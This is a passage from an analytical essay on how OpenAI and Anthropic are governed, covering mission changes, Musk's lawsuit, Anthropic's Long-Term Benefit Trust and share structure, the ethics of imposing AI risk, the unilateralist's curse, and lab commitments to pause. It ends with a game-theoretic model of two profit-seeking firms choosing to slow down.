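| 2016 | Advance AI to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | OpenAI drops the wish to share its plans openly |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | It will develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build it |
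| 2022 | It adds that its AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | It cuts the text to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return |

The earlier rows show that the wording was a poor guide to OpenAI's conduct, although the 2024 deletions have attracted the most criticism. For four years after it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI kept telling the tax authorities that it felt no need to generate a financial return. It added "safely" for the year in which it released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google and led it to respond hurriedly. The later removal of the word is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful. Fried also thinks the removal matters little, because state attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety.

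### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity." He wanted $150 billion for charitable purposes, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure.

Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew this and sued because he had failed to get control of OpenAI. Musk's emails give them some support, since he had leaned towards an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it even before OpenAI's public announcement.

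The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept to it, or that OpenAI did wrong and escaped on a technicality. Even a decision on the merits would have settled a narrower question than whether OpenAI puts benefit first, because a company can keep every promise it made to a donor and still release models too early.

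### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". In an Associated Press report that covered both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

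The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on. A lab has good reasons to protect some information, including details that would help thieves or rivals, and safety staff can break reasonable rules like anyone else. But even if OpenAI's account is true, its remaining researchers have to guess how much they can safely tell an evaluator, and some will presumably say less. Outside evaluators depend on what people inside a lab tell them, so they could lose valuable information.

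### Anthropic's trust and who can change it

Anthropic's founders had worked within OpenAI's structure and designed a different one for their own company. They thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough. The law permits directors to put the public first at times, but Anthropic noted that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Shareholders could therefore remove directors for siding with the public, and no one else had the power to act if directors ignored it.

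In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company promised that the directors they elect would become a majority within four years. The trustees were meant to influence the business through these directors, not run it themselves, and Anthropic expected them to focus mainly on extreme risks.

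Anthropic also made the trust reversible. The trustees could agree on changes with the board or the other shareholders, and a large enough majority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by advisers who helped design the trust, calls it a "modest experiment" and explains that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

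Fried thinks investors' power to remove the trustees makes the trust workable, because trustees who know they can be removed will not push too far. That is a good reason to expect Anthropic to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's, but a much weaker reason to expect the trust to protect the public. If investors strongly opposed a costly delay, Fried would expect the trustees to back off, and that is when the public would most need them to insist.

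The trust took a long time to get its majority on Anthropic's board and then lost it quickly. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that Anthropic announced the majority on 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May another of the trustees' directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in early October. The trust therefore went about five months without using its right to a majority. During that time the board had three directors chosen by the trustees and three others, and the company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties.

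The trustees have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees don't need to be able to train a model, but if Anthropic's managers told these four that a model was safe, they would have to rely heavily on somebody else to judge whether the managers were right.

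### What the flotation altered

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created new share classes that separate ownership from control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) and Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
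| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company and control just over half of the general votes. They would keep that control even if they gave away 98% of their shares. If most of them can't agree how to vote, their special share follows the public's votes. That share lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of them left for 90 days.

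The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the supervoting power was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. This blocks one way a lab can drift from its priority on benefit, because fund managers who want a quicker release can't vote the founders out. But investors can still sell their shares, which would make employees poorer and new capital more expensive.

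The founders' share does not protect against the founders themselves drifting from the mission. The trust is supposed to do that, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. The outcome could therefore depend on the employees, and it is hard to predict whom they would support. They may care more about the mission than any fund manager does, but they also own shares. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive against the directors who guarded the mission.

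Anthropic had to file the trust agreement publicly as part of its flotation, which made the trust less secret. Sharma found that to enforce the agreement, outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of a specified group of voting shares for a year and keep holding them until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's size, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, so in practice only the company, the founders and the trustees are likely to enforce the agreement.

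*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which therefore needs some qualification. The trust does have a more direct power under Anthropic's safety policy. If the company wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because other developers' systems make the danger unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

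That is the "someone else will build it" argument, and it is sensible to require a second opinion before a company uses it on its own behalf. But the power comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can change, and Anthropic has already weakened earlier commitments in it.

### Samin's criticisms and the replies

Mikhail Samin, who works on AI safety and governance, argued before the flotation that people trusted Anthropic's formal structure too much. He thought the trust that appoints directors to the company's board might be weak, because an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent those directors from dismissing the chief executive. He found no sign that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trustees had put on the board, cared much about the risk of human extinction. People familiar with the leaders' thinking told him that the exact wording of the company's safety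 policy made little difference to their decisions.

loops gives details that partly support the first complaint. Earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation said that certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one whom investors had elected. Four directors out of seven are 57%, so the trust's majority could not have settled those matters alone. The version of September 2026 no longer had this rule. Together with the publication of the trust agreement, that answers some of Samin's objections, though only after he and others had complained for years.

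Samin's report about the leaders' private attitude is harder to assess because his informants are anonymous, but his argument about investors has better support. In a message about seeking money from Gulf states, Amodei warned that investors who might fund future rounds could gain "soft power" over the company. He thought Anthropic should take what money it could get without making concessions, and hold firm if investors asked for any. Samin doubts that Anthropic would hold firm. He says that it lobbied hard against a "know your customer" rule in California's SB 1047 that hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon, its investor and cloud provider. The lobbying may reflect Amazon's influence, but it doesn't prove that Amazon asked for anything.

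Anthropic had asked some departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal the promise. After the public learned of similar agreements at OpenAI in May 2024, Anthropic kept quiet about its own until a critic exposed them that July. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, then said that such agreements conflicted with the company's mission and that it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones. He also regretted that some had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, but Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his was perfectly explicit on that point. Anthropic corrected the practice, but the episode suggests that its leaders can depart from the mission in small ways without public scrutiny.

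Samin accepts that other AI companies behaved worse over SB 1047. He attributes Anthropic's better conduct to pressure from its own staff, who care about safety and whom it needs to keep. Defenders of the company could accept that explanation, because the risk of losing talented people is still a safeguard. It may be stronger than anything in the certificate of incorporation, but it lasts only as long as the company keeps hiring people who would leave over safety.

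### Two decisions that cost Anthropic something

Anthropic has twice in 2026 given up business for a stated principle. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start. It gave access to a restricted group of companies and other organisations so they could repair their systems first.

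Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model while OpenAI and Google were competing hard for the same customers, which is much better evidence of its priorities than anything it has written. But the cost is hard to measure. The announcement brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and a wave of cyberattacks by its customers would have been terrible for business, so a far-sighted company that cared only about profit might have done the same. OpenAI, whose priorities critics trust less, took a similar precaution with Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

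Withholding a model from customers is also different from slowing its development. Anthropic could still use Mythos Preview in its own research, and it kept releasing more capable models during the year. The case shows that Anthropic will delay a product when the danger is concrete and immediate, but not that it would stop training.

The dispute with the Pentagon involved a more obvious sacrifice. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic still refused to drop the exceptions. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to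 stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the label. Anthropic challenged it in court.

The contract was worth at most about 1% of what Anthropic later earned in one quarter. The label was a much bigger threat because many large companies do some defence work, and Anthropic knew of that threat before it refused. Its leaders evidently meant what they said about those two uses. Giving in would also have been risky, since many employees supported the refusal and might have left. The quarrel did not shut Anthropic out of Washington for good. A photograph in Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei beside Trump at the White House that September, after a meeting of AI executives.

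Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. So Anthropic's refusal may have changed what people think of Anthropic more than what the military can do with AI.

In the Pentagon dispute Anthropic resisted a customer, and with Mythos Preview it postponed revenue. Neither decision required it to let a rival take the lead in AI itself, and its leaders believe their influence depends on that lead. The decisions also didn't test the trust, because Amodei and his colleagues wanted to make the sacrifice. The trust would matter most if the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees did not, and there is no public record of that happening.

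## Who may take this risk on everyone's behalf

If Anthropic's trustees overruled its founders to delay a dangerous model, a few people the public never chose would still be deciding how much danger everyone else should bear. Defenders of mission-led labs mostly argue that such decisions turn out well, but critics also ask who gave the labs the right to make them.

Even proof that founding Anthropic lowered the risk of catastrophe wouldn't show that its founders were entitled to go ahead. Someone might be correct that a neighbour's savings would do more good in a malaria charity and still have no right to take them. Being entitled to act also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an elected government might have the right to build transformative AI and make a terrible mistake by doing so. People who judge actions only by their results will care less about this distinction, but they still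 have a reason to ask who decides, because a small group that answers to nobody may misjudge the results.

### When people may put others at risk

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick observed that risk is a serious problem for anyone who believes in individual rights. If everyone had a right not to be put at any risk by others, nobody could drive a car or light a stove. But if a large enough expected benefit justified any risk, people could risk their neighbours' lives to obtain it.

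Driving is an example of an acceptable risk. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* cites an estimate that road accidents kill 1.2 million people a year. At that rate, a person's chance of dying on the road over 70 years is slightly more than 1%. Most people accept this risk. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, including people who don't drive, and many of those who face the danger also impose it on others. Insurers compensate victims, voters can change speed limits, and courts can take away bad drivers' licences. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a general rule along these lines, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

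A frontier lab does badly by this standard because a few thousand people impose the risk on billions, even though its products might benefit everyone. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at a double-digit percentage, which is roughly ten times the lifetime risk from traffic, or more. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. Road deaths happen separately, so governments can count them and tighten the rules, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Bostrom's later comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery has a similar weakness, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent.

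Defenders can reasonably reply that a careful lab may *lower* the total risk. In the first invented case in the earlier table, founding the lab cuts everyone's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19.5%. Some philosophers, including Johann Frick, think we should judge a risky policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. On this view, officials may vaccinate every child when the vaccine improves each child's odds, even if they can predict that a few will die. By the same reasoning, if a lab improves everyone's odds, no one seems to have grounds for complaint.

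One difficulty is that the lab supplies the estimate. In that example, everyone is worse off if the lab adds three points of risk instead of two when it trails, and the people who have to judge which it is usually own shares in the lab. Health officials, by contrast, can test a vaccine on volunteers first and publish the results.

The lab's founders may also owe people a say even if the estimate is right. Suppose a firm stores explosives carelessly in the middle of a town. A second firm believes it would be more careful and could win most of the first one's customers, so it opens a warehouse next door without asking anyone. The townspeople may be slightly safer, but they could still fairly object that the second firm should have asked them, or helped them get the first warehouse moved. A paramedic can treat an unconscious patient without asking, but only because there is no time and no way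 to ask. OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 had time, though it isn't obvious whom they should have asked.

Critics can't reasonably demand that every individual consent, because eight billion people will never all agree to anything. Waiting would also harm people if AI would have cured their diseases. Whatever happens with AI, somebody will have to live with a choice they opposed. People put up with speed limits they dislike because they had a fair chance to influence the rules. The critics' best complaint is therefore that the labs began without any procedure that gave people a similar chance.

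### The unilateralist's curse

Acting without asking others also makes mistakes more likely, even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person who thought it was a good idea was enough to cause the damage.

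Suppose several actors each estimate a project's value to the world, and any actor whose estimate is positive goes ahead. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, nobody should go ahead, but each actor has about a 16% chance of doing so, because that is the chance that its error is greater than 1. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead about 58% of the time. With ten actors, this rises to 82%.

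Nobody in this example is greedy or biased, and their errors cancel out on average. The bad project can still go ahead because the most optimistic actor decides. The table shows how often the five would go ahead with the same project under other rules.

| Rule | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own judgement | 58% |
| One actor, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% |
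| The five take a majority vote | 3% |
| The five average their estimates and act on the result | 1% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy, one of which is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This may not end the disagreement, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

An actor can also discount its own estimate, as sensible bidders do at auctions because the winner has probably overestimated what the item is worth. The actor should consider what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. If good and bad projects are equally common, an actor on its own could go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of four actors should hold back unless its estimate is above about 1. If the project is worth −1, this higher threshold lowers the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead from about 50% to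 9%.

Finally, an actor can keep its opinion but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor might follow existing laws and customs, call a vote among everyone able to do the project, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if it thinks it would win one.

One objection to deferring to the majority is that much of history's progress may have come from people who ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public, given a vote, might have sided with Ellsberg. His example also does little to justify founding a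 lab, because he gave the public information so that it could make up its own mind, while a founder acts before the public has done so.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, is a closer parallel, because he meant well, acted alone, and reasoned that somebody else would build the bomb. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say that he thereby unilaterally set off Britain's bomb project.

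The model fits AI labs poorly in some ways. It assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but the case for a careful lab is that the builder matters. It also assumes that nothing happens unless one of the actors goes ahead. Google was already building AI in 2015, so OpenAI's founders could not have prevented it by staying out. And AI founders' errors are not independent, because many of them know one another and have read the same books. If five actors' errors were always identical, the chance that at least one went ahead would be only 16%, but a vote wouldn't lower it, because all five would vote the same way.

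The model fits much better if the project is "start one more frontier lab to make AI safer". Many people had the skills and contacts to try. Those who thought it would do harm held back, which left the most optimistic to go ahead. Founders should therefore expect that they were too optimistic, and should have lowered their estimates of the benefit to correct for this. The desire for money or fame, which the model leaves out, makes the bias worse.

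A vote among existing labs would not correct this. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting only those able to act vote leaves out people who could have become able but never tried because they judged the project too dangerous. Many AI safety researchers fit this description. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a case where two of three capable actors favour a project but nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that those millions may deserve a vote.

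### Who decides what broad benefit means

A lab that promises to benefit everyone also has to decide what counts as a benefit. In June 2015, a month after his first email to Musk about the project, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that required, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide". The five he had in mind were himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This was only a proposal, but it would have let five men who had all made their money in American technology decide the hard cases for everyone.

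People disagree about what broad benefit means. It could mean that everyone can use AI, that everyone gets a share of the profits, or that everyone has some say over what AI does. OpenAI's founders emphasised use at first. Musk said in 2015 that the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted by Bostrom). When OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, it was promising people a share of the money, but it has never given the public a vote.

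Safety researchers disagreed about OpenAI's openness from the beginning. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought it was right to fear that only a few people would have the power to create AGI and set its values. Bostrom separated this political problem from the technical problem of alignment, and argued that openness can help with one while making the other worse.

If every developer has the same methods, none is likely to get far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits, but any that stopped would fall behind. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can take that time, while one in a tight race would lose its lead to somebody less careful. Developers face the same problem with safeguards that make an AI slower or less capable.

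He also doubted that spreading the technology would always make its use safer. If it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and expensive to defend against one, each additional independent group able to make one increases the danger. Openness could even help a small group take control, if the last step towards superintelligence turned out to be a single clever idea that anyone could combine with shared knowledge.

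Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, and openness about goals and governance was generally good. Openness about code and research seemed to him fairly harmless early in AI development and risky near the end. A lab could therefore start open and close later, but everyone would know it could, so its early openness would not be a credible promise to share advanced AI. By 2018, OpenAI had stopped stating in its tax filings that it wanted to share its plans openly.

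Keeping the research secret brings back the danger OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid, that one company could gain power over everyone else. A lab needs a long lead to have time for caution, and the same lead gives it that power. A company that got superintelligence a year before its rivals might use the year for safety tests or to make itself impossible to remove from power, and outsiders would have to trust it to choose the tests.

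In a January 2026 essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei ranked AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the chief executive of one to say. AI companies control huge data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day and could try to brainwash them. He thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be enough. He suggested that companies might publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

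A few weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power, and that it had come about "almost by accident". Luck certainly played a part, but Anthropic's founders set out to work at the frontier because they thought it would give them influence, and they arranged to keep just over half of the general votes when the company sold shares to the public. Amodei's discomfort is a reason to think better of him, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to restrain him.

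### What the public has and hasn't agreed to

Carlsmith goes further than Amodei. He thinks no private company should be able to gamble with everyone's lives, and when he joined Anthropic he wrote that he supports attempts to stop any company from ever getting that power. He added that ideally no single government or group of governments would have it either, though he was less sure this was feasible. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, would be allowed to continue.

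He reconciles this with working at Anthropic because he also thinks the company does more good than harm in the world as it is. His position is coherent, since someone can oppose private armies and still prefer one commander to another. But he concedes that Anthropic lacks the right that the argument's last premise gives it, and he relies on other people's conduct to excuse what Anthropic does.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Public support would be required even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe. In its announcement, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent".

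The statement came out in October 2025 and has more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories include Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Five Nobel laureates and two former US national security officials, Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, also signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. So did several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but people who sign a petition are not a representative sample of the public.

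Carlsmith had not signed when a reader asked him about it. He supports the right kind of global ban, but he hesitated over the demand for public buy-in because he wanted to work out what public support an otherwise safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. This is a fair worry, since a majority might reject a safe technology out of prejudice, and electricity was introduced without a referendum. But electricity is a poor comparison for transformative AI, because nobody thought it had at least a 10% chance of ending humanity's future.

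Opinion polls give a rough idea of what Americans would agree to. In a survey of 2,000 adults, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll deserves some suspicion, but other polls have found similar views. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans that year had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly.

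The public is not demanding that AI be abandoned. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Common Dreams reports that over two-thirds of voters backed a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until there were guardrails, yet the AI Policy Institute (2026) found that most preferred rules for safe deployment to an outright ban.

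Americans seem to accept AI on conditions. In June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. No lab has shown this, and Anthropic said in 2023 that nobody knew how. So a lab trying to build superintelligence can't claim that the public has consented. Millions of people use its products, but using a chatbot doesn't imply consent to superintelligence.

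### The reply that governments have declined to decide

Defenders of the labs can answer that democracies don't decide such things by opinion poll. Companies normally need permission to develop a technology only if the law requires it. Legislators have heard the warnings, often from the labs themselves, and no American law forbids building superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, while some leaders of AI companies have called for one so that regulation can catch up. If elected politicians can act and choose not to, it seems odd to blame the companies for deciding themselves.

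This is a strong reply to the charge that the labs are defying the public's representatives, but weaker evidence that those representatives gave permission. Congress may have failed to act because its members disagree or don't understand the technology, and the companies have contributed to the inaction. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic helped to soften it. The industry can't fairly cite the absence of rules it lobbied against as evidence of the public's consent.

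A lab has a stronger case for taking this risk if it asks for a regulator able to stop it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the government should make developers test frontier models for dangers such as loss of control, and be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Whatever Amodei's motives, the proposal would give voters more control over the risk than they have now. But the passages Axios quotes are about releasing models, and a company can also do great harm with a dangerous model it never releases.

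Even a good American law would come from a legislature that represents only about 4% of the people at risk. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when a project affects the whole world, leaving the decision to national law only moves the unilateralist's curse from individual actors to countries, because the country keenest on the project will be the one to allow it. A voter in Ohio could help replace the politicians who let the labs continue, but people in Kenya or Peru, who would face the same danger, could not.

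## When such a lab should slow down or stop

Voters in Kenya or Peru can't restrain an American lab, so they depend heavily on its willingness to restrain itself. The case for founding a lab that puts benefit first also depends on that willingness. Careful and careless labs both keep building while tests go well, but a careful lab holds back when the results are bad. If no result would make a lab hold back, calling it careful doesn't help people predict what it will do.

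The founders' reasoning makes it hard to say what result should make the lab slow down or stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab thinks its next system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its rival's has a 30% chance. By the founders' reasoning, the lab should go first if the rival is certain to go ahead. Now suppose researchers find that the problem is much harder than they thought, and the figures rise to 60% and 70%. The same reasoning still tells the lab to go first. A lab that only compares itself with its rivals will keep going as long as it thinks it is safer than they are, however dangerous its own work becomes. It needs either a limit that doesn't depend on its rivals or a way to change what they do.

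### Stopping alone, stopping if others do, and slowing by agreement

A lab can stop without anyone else's permission. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that stopping alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would mostly change which lab was in front. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

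A lab can also promise to stop if others do. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Such a promise is easy to make, but if every lab makes it and then waits for the others, nobody stops. Anthropic's version also depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead.

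Finally, labs can agree on a common pace, or a government can set one for them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which assessors estimate the risk each company poses and the government limits that risk. A company could move ahead whenever it had strong evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. In the group's worked example, which Gan uses, the system cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are judgements by the group, which admits that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse a system that relies on subjective estimates.

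Favaro and Clark say a credible pause needs three things in advance: what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The labs' promises have mostly been vague about at least one of these.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

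Keeping this promise would remove a competitor just when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, and people tend to found labs because they distrust the existing ones. By the autumn of 2026, there was at least an arguable case for invoking the clause. Anthropic had the best safety grade in the industry and, in Parekh's judgement, had overtaken OpenAI, while Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. Instead, the two companies were preparing rival share sales. The clause also sets no limit on how dangerous OpenAI's own systems can be, and it never applies while OpenAI is in front.

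Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic's models were about to become too capable for its safeguards, the company would pause training until it had strengthened them. The policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each higher level required stronger safeguards. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

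In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act. Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause on its own. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits, more narrowly, to delay development if it is ahead of its rivals and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

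These revisions moved the policy away from a fixed limit and towards a comparison with rivals, which by itself may never require a lab to stop. Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it wouldn't keep is worth very little, and that only a lab in the lead is in a position to wait. Still, it gave up the stricter promise as its models were getting closer to the dangers the promise was meant to address.

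Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board and now works at Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less sure a partial pause would help. He says that whether a lab should pause in an unclear case depends on what the pause would achieve. This is sensible, since a pause that lets engineers repair a known fault, or that persuades a government to act, is worth much more than one that only lets a rival catch up. But nearly every real case will be unclear, and the people estimating what a pause would achieve would lose money by pausing.

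Dario Amodei stated a firmer condition in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes safe AI is possible, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This condition doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it oddly puts the burden of proof on showing that safe AI is impossible. Most Americans in the polls want companies to show that people can control superhuman AI before building it. Amodei didn't say what evidence would convince him that they can't.

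### When two firms that want only profit would slow down

Labs often say they can't slow down because a rival would press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down anyway, without a government to make them. Their model works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed.
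2. A safety threshold, which represents the level of AI that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1.
3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger may grow as the more capable firm gets further ahead of the threshold.
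4. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. If both advance equally, both earn more.

Suppose profits grow at a rate *k* when both firms race. If the firms instead keep level with the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at *gk*, but there is no danger. In the simplest case, where the danger above the threshold is a constant *λ* a year, both firms do better by keeping to the threshold when

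*λ* > (1 − *g*)*k*.

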